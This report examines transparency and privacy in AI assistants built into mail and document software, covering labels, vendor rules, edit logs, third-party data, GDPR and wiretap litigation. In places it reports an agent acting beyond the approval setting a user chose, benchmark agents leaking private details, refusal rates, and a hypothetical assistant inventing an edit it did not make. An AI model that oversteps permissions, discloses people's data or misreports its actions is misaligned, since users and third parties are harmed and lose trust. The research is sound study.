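In interviews, 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed label, although six thought people would skip it as they skip cookie banners. Fifteen proposed a short label that opens into a longer one. This would suit a summary card, where the visible part could read "AI summary of 12 messages" and a click could show when the software made the summary, what it didn't read and how to turn the feature off. Many people won't click, so information that affects whether they rely on the summary belongs in the visible part.

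### Labels people stop seeing, and labels that aren't there

Habituation means that people respond less to something as they see it repeatedly. Prajod and colleagues leave its effect on AI labels to future research, but studies of security warnings have followed people for longer. A 2018 study by Anthony Vance and colleagues combined brain scans, eye tracking and a three-week field experiment. People paid less attention to a warning as they saw it repeatedly, but their attention declined less when its appearance changed.

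Changing an AI label's look every few days to keep it noticeable would make it harder to recognise. It is acceptable for users to stop noticing the heading on a summary, as long as it is still there when they wonder who wrote the text. Indicators that interrupt people should be rare. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions could teach them to confirm everything automatically. For example, a mail assistant that asks permission to open each message could train its user to click "Yes" without thinking when it asks to send one.

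Labelling only some items creates a different problem, because people also draw conclusions from a missing label. In a 2020 study, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues attached warnings to some false news headlines and left other false ones unmarked. Participants rated the unmarked headlines as more accurate than did people who saw no warnings at all, apparently because they assumed somebody had checked them. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified.

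*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) applies Pennycook's finding to AI labels. Disclosure rules generally require a mark on AI-generated content but not on human work, so viewers may assume that anything unmarked is human. The study's own experiment labelled both kinds of face, sometimes wrongly. It found no evidence that participants could reliably tell from a face whether AI had made it, so they were poorly placed to catch a wrong label. Readers of a polished business email may have even less to go on than people looking at a face.

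If a document editor marks text from its built-in drafting tool but not text pasted from a separate chatbot, a colleague could reasonably conclude that a person wrote the pasted text. Users can make a similar mistake about what AI has read. When a short Gmail thread has no summary card, a user may think Gmail hasn't processed it, although the spam filter has scanned it.

An editor can't verify that a person composed the text they typed, so it can't reliably label passages "human-written". Stating what the AI label covers is better. The document's information panel could read "Marks show text produced with this editor's AI tools. Text pasted from elsewhere has no mark."

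### What Microsoft, Google and Apple advise

Microsoft, Google and Apple all publish advice on designing AI features. Microsoft Research's *How to better design AI* explains that older advice wasn't enough because AI systems are unpredictable and change as they adapt to users. They therefore often violate established usability principles, such as the expectation that a button does the same thing every time.

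Saleema Amershi and colleagues published Microsoft's main list of 18 guidelines in 2019, after 49 design practitioners tested them on 20 existing products. Under these guidelines, designers should make clear what the system can do and how often it may be wrong, let people easily dismiss or correct it, explain why it did something, and notify people when its capabilities change. Such notices would have helped Gmail users in 2025, many of whom couldn't tell an old setting from a new one.

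Google's *People + AI Guidebook* focuses on users' mental models, their beliefs about how a product works. It recommends explaining the data behind a result when the explanation can affect a decision, and helping people judge when to trust the output. A sparkle icon on a travel result doesn't meet this standard, as Google's own study suggests.

In its *Human Interface Guidelines*, Apple asks developers to tell people where an app uses AI and to keep them in control. Apple's older advice on machine learning also separates features that act only on request from proactive ones, and visible features from invisible ones. For example, a list of suggested words is visible, while a keyboard that learns how someone types and adjusts the area around each key is invisible.

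The three companies largely agree that products should explain their AI features and let people control them. Apple's distinctions are the most useful for features that are on by default because they separate a summary that users can see from processing that they can't. Microsoft offers the most guidance on what happens after the first day of use. All of this advice is voluntary, and a company's own products may not follow it. For example, Microsoft's guidelines call for controls over what the system monitors and how it behaves, yet some versions of Office had no separate switch for Copilot.

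### How the assistant should answer for itself

If a feature has a chat box, users can ask it what it is or what it has done instead of looking for an indicator. The reply depends on how the developer trained the model and on instructions, which users usually can't see, from the company that built the model into a product.

Two AI companies have published detailed rules for this. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers the company's general-access Claude models. It relies mainly on explaining reasons, in the hope that Claude "could construct any rules we might come up with itself". OpenAI's *Model Spec* is organised around authority. Some of its rules are fixed, while others are defaults that the user or the deploying company (OpenAI's "developer") can change.

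According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the 18 August 2026 revision of the Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. The notes list no change to the October 2025 rules on lying, confidential instructions or steering users.

Under Anthropic's constitution, a company that deploys Claude may give it another name and personality, but Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even if the company wants it to. The rule covers only sincere questions, so Claude may still claim to be human in fiction, such as a game in which the user has asked it to play a human character.

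OpenAI addresses this through a general rule that the assistant should not mislead anyone by making false statements or withholding facts that would materially change the person's understanding. It allows pleasantries, such as an answer to "how are you?", only where they are unlikely to make the user think the model is human. But a developer can override the rule against lying with an explicit instruction, so that rule alone would not stop a company from telling its assistant to claim to be a person. OpenAI's usage policies or Article 50 of the EU's AI Act might prevent that.

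Both documents let the deploying company keep some things secret for legitimate reasons, such as protecting its written instructions from competitors. They differ on how far the assistant may go to keep them secret. Anthropic lets Claude decline to reveal its instructions or which model a product uses, but Claude may not deny being Claude or suggest that it is a different model.

OpenAI gives the example of a company that has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want users to know. If a user asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4, OpenAI approves the reply that Fred isn't sure and is "just a bot". The company's instructions to the model include the answer, so "not sure" is untrue. Under Anthropic's rules, the assistant would have to decline to answer instead. When OpenAI began moving sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model, it promised in October 2025 that ChatGPT would continue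 to tell users which model is active when they ask.

OpenAI bars the assistant from silently applying an instruction that materially changes the answer if that would mislead the user, unless the developer has explicitly marked the instruction as confidential. For example, an assistant told to use only metric units should mention that it can't answer in miles. The assistant should refuse rather than lie, and it may never lie to protect an instruction it merely assumes is confidential.

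Two of OpenAI's arguments for giving developers so much freedom are weak when a feature is on by default. The first is that companies that impose overly restrictive rules on users should lose business to competitors. But an employee whose mail program gains an assistant overnight didn't choose it and may not be able to replace the program. The second is that anyone can get a transparent experience from OpenAI's own consumer products, but the employee can't use ChatGPT to find out what the mail assistant has been instructed to hide.

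**Influence the assistant would not disclose.** Under Anthropic's test for manipulation, something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. Persuasion through relevant evidence passes because explaining it doesn't weaken it. An email assistant would fail if it praised the paid plan whenever a user sounded tired.

OpenAI prohibits the assistant from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", including by selective emphasis or by concealing relevant facts. It also rules out earning revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. The rule on steering covers the assistant's own agenda, but a developer may have one too. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the assistant to argue against affirmative action, and the assistant does so without telling the user about the instruction. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not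 know about it and generally permits such customisation, but notes that some intentional deception breaks its usage policies.

Anthropic's test catches more of these cases because it depends on whether Claude would be comfortable disclosing the influence, regardless of whose idea it was. But it is also vaguer, and an auditor can more easily check whether a developer marked an instruction as confidential than whether Claude would have been comfortable with disclosure.

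Neither document guarantees how a model behaves. OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Spec a "north star" and presents tests of how closely models follow it. A vendor that relies on these rules should run its own tests inside the finished product, because the product's instructions and interface can change the model's answers.

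### Autocomplete has no turn to speak

These rules are mostly designed for conversations, in which a user can ask a question and the assistant can add a warning. An inline suggestion tool allows neither. Whatever the model produces appears at the cursor. If it produced "I am an AI and may be wrong", the writer could accidentally accept that sentence with a keypress and send it to a customer.

OpenAI points out that when another company uses its models through a programming interface, the assistant has no way to determine whether a separate end user exists or how its output relates to what that person sees. The application could show the same sentence in faint type, silently replace a paragraph with it or send it straight to a database. The model can't disclose an edit if it has no information that the application will use its output to make one.

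Rules against lying are also hard to apply to completions, because they are written in the writer's voice. Anthropic applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions. A suggestion such as "I really enjoyed our meeting" isn't one, because it isn't a claim that the model attended. The writer becomes responsible for the sentence by accepting it. But a completion such as "as we agreed on Tuesday" can mislead the writer, who may assume the software found the agreement in an earlier email.

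Influence is even harder to signal. Suppose a vendor adjusts its suggestions to slightly favour its own products. Each suggested phrase might look harmless, and the model would never have a moment to disclose the pattern. Anthropic's test still makes sense, but the vendor has to apply it to the whole feature before release by asking whether it would be willing to describe the adjustment on the settings page.

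Anthropic's constitution doesn't fully apply to models it trains for specialised purposes, and other vendors may use a small model of their own for autocomplete because suggestions have to appear within a fraction of a second. A product's chat assistant could therefore have published rules of conduct while its autocomplete has none. Users would then depend on faint type, labels and logs for an honest account of what the autocomplete is doing.

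### "Did you change this paragraph?"

Priya is writing a grant application in a document editor that has a rewriting tool, inline suggestions and a chat assistant. She notices the sentence "We aim to deliver the results by June", but she remembers writing the firmer "We will deliver". Her colleague Daniel has also worked on the document. She asks the chat assistant, "Did you change this paragraph?"

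The assistant receives her question and the current document, but no earlier version or record of edits. A language model has no access to previous requests unless the software includes them in the new one, and the rewriting tool may run as a separate request or on another model.

"No, I didn't" would present a guess as a fact. It could also mislead Priya even if it were true of the chat model, because by "you" she probably means any AI in the editor. "Yes, I softened it to sound more realistic" would be worse, because the assistant would be inventing both an action and a motive. It might agree simply because the question suggests that it did something. The assistant also can't tell from whether "aim to" sounds like AI, because Daniel could just as easily have written it.

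A truthful answer would be, "I can't tell, because I can't see earlier versions or a record of edits. One of the editor's AI tools may have changed the paragraph, or a person may have. You could check the version history, or paste the old wording here and I'll compare the two." The assistant should suggest the version history only if the editor has one. It also shouldn't cite privacy as the reason it can't see edits if the real reason is that nobody built a log.

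For a better answer, the product must record these details each time AI changes the text:

- the document and passage, using an identifier that still works if someone moves the paragraph
- the wording before and after the change
- the feature and model version, and whether a person or an automatic setting started it
- any instruction the person gave, such as "make this more cautious"
- who accepted the change, and when, or that nobody had to accept it
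- any later changes to the same words, by people or by AI

The chat assistant also needs permission to search this log. Without it, the assistant has to say that it doesn't know, even though the answer is in the log. With access, it could answer, "Yes. You used Rewrite on this paragraph on Tuesday at 14:12 and accepted the result. It changed 'will deliver' to 'aim to deliver'. Daniel changed the next sentence on Wednesday." The editor could offer a button beside the answer that restores the old sentence without undoing Daniel's work.

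OpenAI similarly recommends that assistants that take actions show a summary of the main points first and provide a more detailed audit trail on request. Priya doesn't need to see every small detail, but she does need to be able to open the original log entry, because the assistant could misread the log as easily as an email.

Inline suggestions are harder to record clearly. If Priya accepts eight words and then replaces three, a percentage of "AI-written" text would look precise but mean little. The log can instead show the suggestion, her acceptance and her later changes. Recording every suggestion she ignored would add little for her and would give anyone else with access a detailed picture of how she writes.

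The log contains copies of old text, so it can expose a sentence that Priya deleted for good reason. It should have the same access rights as the document's version history and be deleted when the history is. The vendor shouldn't collect the logged text as telemetry. Microsoft 365's audit log records when employees use Copilot and which files it draws on, but that log is for administrators and investigators. Priya has to be able to read this log herself to answer her question, and her manager doesn't need a ranking of who accepts the most AI edits.

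When the log is empty, the assistant can answer "no" only if every AI tool in the editor writes to it and logging began early enough. If logging began on Wednesday, the assistant should say that it found no AI edits since Wednesday, because an AI tool may have rewritten the text on Tuesday.

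## Asking before the assistant uses or acts on other people's data

An account holder's consent, however carefully a vendor obtains it, covers only one of the people whose information an assistant will handle. Maria, the packaging saleswoman, can agree to let an assistant read her mailbox, but she can't agree for her customer Tom, who wrote many of the messages in it, or for Tom's colleague Lena, whose sick leave he mentioned.

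*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that imitated one of the researchers by drawing on ten years of his personal messages. Those messages involved 2,949 other people, who had not explicitly consented. The researchers see the same problem in a plugin that OpenAI released in August 2026, which lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. Critics of the plugin worried mainly about the person at the other end of each conversation, who gets no notice and can't opt out.

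People have long shown messages to spouses, secretaries and colleagues without asking the sender. If every use of a message needed permission from everyone in it, much of this sharing would be wrong. A product team needs a way to tell which of the assistant's uses differ enough from ordinary sharing to need permission.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed one in 2004. Under her theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which somebody shared it. Secrecy isn't the test, because it can be fine to tell one person a fact and wrong to tell another. The theory describes each flow with five parameters:

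- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender, who passes it on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the type of information, such as a diagnosis or a phone number
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or because the law requires it

A family doctor can properly send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist who will treat the patient. If the doctor sends it to the patient's employer, the recipient and the transmission principle have changed, and most people would object.

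For example, suppose the CRM assistant at Maria's firm reads Tom's request that the quote go to him instead of Lena, and copies "on sick leave until March" into Lena's customer record. Three weeks later Owen, who handles renewals at the firm, asks the assistant to write to the purchasing director at Lena's company. It drafts: "As Lena is on sick leave until March, could you approve the renewal yourself?"

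| Parameter | Tom's email | The CRM record | The draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Lena | Lena | Lena |
| Sender | Tom | Maria's firm, through the assistant | Owen, through the assistant |
| Recipient | Maria | The whole sales team | Lena's purchasing director |
| Type of information | An absence and its cause | A health detail in a sales record | A health detail used as a reason to hurry |
| Transmission principle | So that the quote reaches the right person | For any future sales purpose | To get a renewal signed |

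Tom told Maria about the sick leave so that she would redirect a quote. A record that read "contact Tom until March" would have been enough for that. The longer entry exposes Lena's health information to people who don't need it. The draft could do more damage, because the director may know only that Lena is away. Owen never saw Tom's email, so he can't tell that the detail came from a passing remark.

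A conventional access check would not catch any of this, because Maria was allowed to read the email, Owen was allowed to open the record, and the assistant used only data its user could see.

The theory has limits because people disagree about norms, and few are settled for AI. A salesperson who remembers that a client was ill and asks how she is may seem kind, but intrusive if the salesperson learned of the illness from a database. Nissenbaum treats existing norms as a starting point and allows new flows of information that better serve the purposes of a setting, but vendors and their critics will disagree about which flows do.

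Whether software counts as a recipient is also debatable. A vendor can argue that nobody new has learned anything if it summarises Tom's email and keeps nothing, but not if it keeps the text to improve its own products.

### What researchers have studied

In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on how assistants designed for one person affect others. They searched five databases for work from January 2022 to September 2026, screened 3,470 records and read 237 papers in full. Of these, 48 met their criteria, and they found ten more through Google Scholar and citation searches. Each study had to connect an assistant organised around one user, the involvement of another person, and an identifiable risk.

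The 58 studies contained 118 such risks, 94 of them supported by the study's own evidence. Chen and colleagues found five ways in which other people become involved:

- several people use the same assistant or account
- one person's assistant communicates or negotiates with others
- separate accounts share a memory, database or other infrastructure
- information about someone arrives through another person's emails, files or calendar
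- microphones or cameras pick up people nearby

Lena became involved through another person's email. Researchers have paid little attention to cases like hers, which account for only eight of the 123 times the review classified an affected person's role. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, not how common or serious each problem is in real use.

The review also sorts the risks into five areas: confusing who said what, moving information from one person's context into another's, coordinating groups badly, obeying the wrong person, and disrupting relationships. The draft to Lena's director is mainly an example of the second. Inference also moves information between contexts, since an agent with access to mail, calendars and documents can combine scattered details into a sensitive conclusion about someone who appears in them.

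The review found that researchers had built or tested a response to only 32 of the 118 risks. They had proposed one for another 70, and the review found none for the remaining 16. The tested tools for letting affected people consent or have control dealt with cameras and microphones, for example by cropping images before upload or filtering out other speakers, so a team that wants to give Lena a say over a mailbox has few tested designs to follow.

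### Agents that complete the task but share too much

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) uses contextual integrity to test computer-use agents, which operate several applications on a person's behalf. Its benchmark, AgentCIBench, simulates a workspace with a messenger, calendar, to-do list, map, shop and code editor. Each scenario specifies the applications' contents, an everyday request, a recipient, and which items the agent must and must not share.

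The researchers wrote 28 starting scenarios by hand. An automated search then altered them and kept the versions in which stand-in agents completed the task but disclosed something inappropriate. In 75 of the final 117 scenarios, the request is vague, such as "summarise my list", and the agent may send everything. In another 24, the content would suit a different recipient. In the other 18, private items appear beside the ones the agent needs.

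In the main experiment, 15 agents received the contents of the applications as text and wrote the final message or calendar entry. Utility is the share of scenarios in which an agent included everything required, and leakage is the share in which it disclosed at least one prohibited item. An agent that refuses to do anything leaks nothing, so the researchers also calculated leakage among the tasks that agents attempted:

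*engaged leakage = leakage ÷ (1 − refusal rate)*

GPT-5.4, for example, leaked in 18.8% of scenarios but refused 41.9% of them, so its engaged leakage was 18.8% ÷ 0.581, or 32.4%.

| Agent | Utility | Leakage | Refusal | Engaged leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% | 54.5% |
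| Grok 4.3 | 78.6% | 91.5% | 0.0% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

Twelve of the 15 agents leaked in more than half the scenarios, and average leakage was 67.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at including the required information but the worst at leaving out the rest. A vendor that chooses a model by how well it completes tasks would therefore learn little about how well it withholds information.

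Goel and Gurevych also had Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 operate the applications. Opus leaked information in six of the 14 runs in which it produced a message or entry, and Sonnet did so in eight of ten. In one run, a user asked Opus to send Nora a status update with the remaining items on a to-do list. Opus sent all twelve, including errands involving a vet and a plumber. In another, Sonnet put confidential personnel information about three people into an update for a colleague.

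These percentages don't predict how often an agent will leak in an ordinary office, because the search selected for scenarios that cause leaks. The workspace also had no email program or CRM, and vendors have since released newer models. The comparison between agents is more informative, since they all faced the same scenarios.

When the researchers told three of the models to name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing, average engaged leakage fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and utility rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. A separate filter that removed private material from finished drafts also reduced leakage, but it cut utility to 22.5% because it had no information about the task. A product team should give the assistant the recipient and purpose before it drafts anything. Even with the instructions, the models still leaked in roughly one attempt in six, which is too often for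 an assistant to send messages unchecked.

### What European law requires towards third parties

In the EU, Lena has rights against Maria's firm even if she has never dealt with it. Article 14 of the GDPR applies when a controller gets personal data from someone other than the person the data describes. The controller must tell that person its identity, what data it holds, where the data came from, why and on what legal ground it uses the data, who receives the data, how long it will keep the data, and what rights the person has.

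The firm normally has to do this within a month. If it uses the data to contact Lena, it must tell her in the first message at the latest. If it plans to disclose the data to someone else, such as her director, it must tell her by the time it first does so. When people write about themselves, Article 13 applies instead and requires the company to give them similar information when it collects the data.

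A company doesn't have to notify someone who already has the information, or if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. If it skips notice because of the impossibility or effort, it must still protect the person's interests, for instance by publishing the information. That exception is plausible for a feature that briefly processes thousands of names in old threads, but much weaker for a CRM that creates a record with the person's email address, because the company can then easily contact them.

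Notice doesn't make the processing lawful. Maria's firm could rely on legitimate interests to record that Lena is away, but that basis isn't enough to record her illness, which is health data under Article 9. The firm would probably need Lena's explicit consent, and neither Maria's click nor Tom's email counts as that. The assistant should leave the illness out of the record.

Personal mail is different because the GDPR's household exemption excludes purely personal or household activities. A man who asks an assistant to find his sister's new address in old family emails doesn't have to send her a privacy notice. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that the exemption only excludes such activity from the regulation and doesn't give permission for it. The EU's Court of Justice reads the exemption narrowly, and held in 2014 that it didn't cover a home security camera that also filmed the street.

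The exemption also doesn't protect the vendor. According to the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. The mail company that processes the sister's messages may therefore be covered even if her brother is exempt.

### From Gmail scanning to AI note-takers

Americans who correspond with account holders have mostly relied on wiretap laws, which restrict the interception of communications. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows interception if one party consents, so the account holder's agreement may be enough. The California Invasion of Privacy Act requires consent from all parties in the situations it covers.

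People without Gmail accounts sued Google under these laws for scanning their messages to target advertising. Google argued that anyone who emails a Gmail user accepts automated processing. In September 2013, Judge Lucy Koh refused to dismiss most of the case and did not accept that sending an email implied consent to Google's use of it. But in March 2014 she refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class, because the court would have had to examine what different people knew and had agreed to.

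*Matera v. Google*, a later case brought on behalf of people without Gmail accounts, ended in a settlement that the court approved in 2018. The settlement restricted Google's scanning for advertising but paid nothing to ordinary class members. Google had already announced in 2017 that it would stop using the content of consumer Gmail to personalise ads. Neither case produced a final ruling on whether the scanning was lawful.

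The current cases depend largely on whether the AI vendor is a tool of its customer or an outsider listening in. Some courts treat the vendor as an extension of its customer, much like a tape recorder, unless it actually uses the conversation for its own purposes. Others treat it as an outsider if it is merely capable of doing so. Judge Susan Illston took the second approach in August 2025, in a case about an AI system that takes pizza orders by phone, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025).

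Otter.ai, which records and transcribes meetings, argued that it merely serves the host who invites it. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that this argument failed at the dismissal stage because the plaintiffs plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them to develop its own models. According to O'Connell, in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, the lead plaintiff never had an Otter account and was recorded by another participant's note-taker.

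On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee allowed the core claims against Otter.ai to continue under the federal and California wiretap laws and an Illinois law on biometric data. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she found recording, transcribing and retaining private conversations without consent to be a plausible injury. By contrast, the plaintiffs in *Thele v. Google* had not identified anything that Gemini accessed. Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims against Otter, with permission to amend them. A judge at this stage assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so her order isn't a finding that Otter broke the law.

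Granola, another note-taker, captures sound from the user's computer without sending a visible bot into the meeting. It can notify other participants, but the complaint says customers have to turn the notices on. In *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, Bleicher and Landis (2026) describe how the plaintiff tries to get around the federal one-party rule. That rule doesn't apply if someone intercepts a conversation to commit a separate crime or civil wrong, and the plaintiff argues that breaking California's law counts. O'Connell reports that Lee found a similar theory plausible in the Otter case.

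In the SoundHound case, a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant heard that the call would be recorded. She alleges that nobody told her an outside AI company would receive the conversation and keep it to improve its models. If she is right, people can't tell from a notice about recording who will use what they say.

| Case | Dispute | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation* | Scanning mail for advertising | Class action refused in March 2014; no final ruling on the scanning |
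| *Matera v. Google* | The same scanning, for people without Gmail | Settlement approved in 2018 |
| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* | AI that takes pizza orders | California claims allowed to proceed in August 2025 |
| *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation* | Meeting recordings and AI training | Core claims allowed to proceed in August 2026 |
| *Chamberlain v. Granola* | Note-taker that other participants can't see | Filed in July 2026; pending in October |
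| *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* | AI that answers restaurant calls | Pending in a California state court in October 2026 |
| *Thele v. Google* | Gemini on by default in Gmail | Dismissed in July 2026 for lack of standing; plaintiffs have amended their complaint |

An email summariser's legal position differs somewhat from a note-taker's, because the California provision at the centre of these cases covers communications in transit, and a vendor can argue that a delivered email is no longer in transit. In 2013 Koh also dismissed a claim under a separate rule on confidential communications, partly because email by its nature leaves a written record. But an assistant that processes mail on arrival, or keeps it to train models, would be harder to defend. A vendor can reduce this risk under either approach by giving up, in its contract, any right to use correspondents' messages for its own purposes.

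### Reading, storing, inferring, sharing and sending

A single permission to "use your mailbox" covers actions with very different effects on other people. The following table is a recommendation, and the law in some places is stricter.

| Action | Notice to the third party | Account holder's confirmation | Third party's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a message to help its owner | A public privacy notice is usually enough | When the feature starts | Not normally |
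| Storing a detail in a shared record | Direct notice if the record is about them | Before saving, unless the detail is routine | For health and other sensitive details |
| Inferring something nobody wrote | Direct notice if anyone keeps or uses it | Before anyone relies on it | For sensitive conclusions |
| Sharing a detail with someone new | If they would not expect it | Each time, showing the detail and the recipient | If it is sensitive or somebody gave it in confidence |
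| Sending a message | The person it mentions needs the same notice as for sharing | Each message, with its exact text and recipients | As for sharing |

The assistant needs the least permission to read Tom's messages, because Maria is already allowed to read everything he sent her. This holds only if the vendor processes the message for her and then discards it. Tom should have to agree before the vendor trains a general model on his words, because the training does nothing for the conversation in which he wrote them.

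Saving a detail about someone changes who can see it and for how long. Confirming every new phone number would be tedious, so the assistant could save routine business details automatically and show them to the user in a weekly list. It should not save details about someone's health, religion or family problems unless that person has agreed, even if the user approves.

Even accurate inferences need care. If an assistant guesses from three missed meetings and a clinic's calendar invitation that Lena is seriously ill, it could mislead the sales team if it's wrong or expose her if it's right. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 of the GDPR also covers data from which someone could deduce sensitive information, so a firm can't avoid the rule by having software infer it.

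Sharing lets a new person or service see information, such as when the assistant answers Owen's question from Maria's mail. Sending a message also puts words in the account holder's name. Whether to tell the recipient that AI wrote them is a separate question. The confirmation for a message should highlight anything about a third party that came from outside the current thread. If Owen saw the note "Lena's sick leave comes from an email Tom sent to Maria" on his draft, he could delete the detail before sending.

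### Ways of asking the account holder

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users control what an AI agent may do, and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The designs differ in how much work they leave to the user and how predictable the result is. The main designs would work as follows when applied to other people's data.

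| Way of asking | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A question before each action | "Send this message to Tom?" | People stop reading the questions |
| Fixed options | Use customers' emails: always, once or never | Too coarse to separate a phone number from an illness |
| Instructions in ordinary language | "Never mention anyone's health" | Often needs AI to interpret it |
| Structured rules | Block health details unless the recipient is the person concerned | Someone has to write the rule and label the data |
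| Prediction by AI | The agent infers permission from the user's request | The user may not know what it has allowed |

Twelve of the 21 proposals tried to reduce the user's work, eleven defined permissions formally, and twelve enforced them predictably, either with ordinary code or by asking the user. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

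The commercial agents tended either to ask constantly or to let another AI system decide. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that needed permission, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode controls a remote browser, where the researchers could not set any permissions, and it opened Gmail freely.

Claude let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". Under "Needs approval", it once created an email draft without asking, and later explained that it had inferred permission from the request. Creating a draft is less serious than sending one, but a user who chose that setting would expect to be asked first. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was clearer because automatic review was off by default and had a visible switch. But the switch applied to every tool in a session, so a user couldn't allow automatic review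 for files but not for messages. These products change often, and some may behave differently now.

Approval fatigue makes constant approval requests less protective than they seem. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research showing that people who get too many prompts ignore warnings or grant more than they intended. A salesperson who approves 60 actions a day will probably approve the message about Lena too. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can misjudge the situation in the same way as the agent it checks.

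It is better to ask less often. The assistant can search Maria's own mail without a prompt, then ask before a detail reaches a new recipient, enters a shared record or leaves the firm. Ordinary code can enforce some of this, such as a rule that no message goes to an outside address without confirmation. Recognising that "back after her operation" is a health detail requires AI, which will miss some of these details.

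All these designs request approval from the account holder, but that approval can't replace Lena's. When her consent is necessary, the prompt should offer to remove the detail or ask her, rather than let Maria or Owen click "Approve".

Recording approvals creates a further problem, since a log of who allowed the message may also disclose the illness. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, recommends logs with several layers and restricted access. The log could show most administrators that Owen approved a message containing a health detail, and reveal the detail only to someone investigating a complaint.

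### When asking everyone is unworkable

Vendors can reasonably object that no assistant could ask every correspondent. The owner of the archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used would have had to contact 2,949 people, some of whom had died. The rest might get similar requests from everyone else they had ever written to, and would soon click through them as they do with cookie banners. The request itself can also reveal information, since asking Lena for permission to store details of her illness would tell her that Tom had mentioned it.

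The objection is convincing against asking everyone about everything, but most uses don't need individual consent if the assistant handles less information, as the GDPR's principle of data minimisation requires. To answer a question about a quote, the assistant can search only the thread that contains it, not ten years of old mail. It can save "contact Tom until March" without the reason. But when Wellyanto and colleagues removed other people's names from their archive, they found that redaction can also stop a system from recalling useful information.

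People can also refuse for a particular conversation. Tom might not mind if Maria's assistant summarises messages about box sizes, but want it to stay out of a thread about a dispute with his employer. Some meeting tools already let every participant pause or stop the transcription, while others leave control to the host, according to MoFo's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers*. In email, the assistant would skip the thread and tell Maria it had, so she didn't mistake an incomplete summary for a full one.

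Tom has no account with Maria's assistant, so he needs somewhere else to register his refusal. Wellyanto and colleagues therefore argue for controls in the messaging platform, which could notify the other person, enforce a refusal for each conversation and withdraw access later. OpenAI's plugin works without these controls, reading a copy of the messages on the user's computer, where the platform can't enforce anyone's refusal. Wellyanto and colleagues leave open whether access should be opt-in or opt-out, because it's too late to get advance permission for old archives.

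Email makes this harder because no single company runs it. If Tom's provider attached a "no AI processing" signal to his message, Google would have to recognise and honour it when the message reached Maria. Mail companies would need a common standard, which still wouldn't stop Maria from pasting the text into a chatbot. But the standard could work for AI features that mail companies build in and turn on themselves, since they control both the mailbox and the AI.

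Lena would benefit least from such a signal. She isn't in the conversation, so she would get no notice from the platform and have no thread to exclude. Unless the firm tells her about the record, her main protection is an assistant that never copies the mention of her illness from Tom's email.

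## Telling recipients that AI helped write a message

Maria's assistant reads Tom's emails and helps her write the replies. If a reply says the boxes will arrive on Thursday, Tom needs the date to be right and hardly cares who typed it. Who wrote it matters more if the reply says "I've looked at your drawings and I'm confident the inserts will fit", because Tom will assume that somebody who knows packaging has checked. If Gemini drafted that sentence and Maria only glanced over it, he is relying on a check that never happened.

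Recipients lose the most by not knowing that AI helped write a message when the message is evidence about the sender, such as whether the sender is sorry, made an effort, knows the subject or holds an opinion.

### What a message is evidence of

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested this idea in two experiments with 399 people. In the first, participants imagined that a community event had gone badly and that a friend, John, had sent them a message apologising or blaming them. Some also saw a line saying that John had written parts of it with the help of AI. They then rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write like that. The researchers turned the two ratings into a score:

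*signal validity for warmth = rating for a warm person ÷ (rating for a warm person + rating for a cold person)*

Ratings of 8 and 2 would give a score of 0.8, making the message good evidence of warmth, while a score of 0.5 would make it no evidence either way. With the AI label, an apology was weaker evidence that John was warm, and blame was weaker evidence that he was cold. In the second experiment, the label lowered the warmth ratings of people who thanked or apologised, but not of people who bragged or blamed. Recipients therefore seem to infer less about the sender from a labelled message, without necessarily thinking worse of people for using AI.

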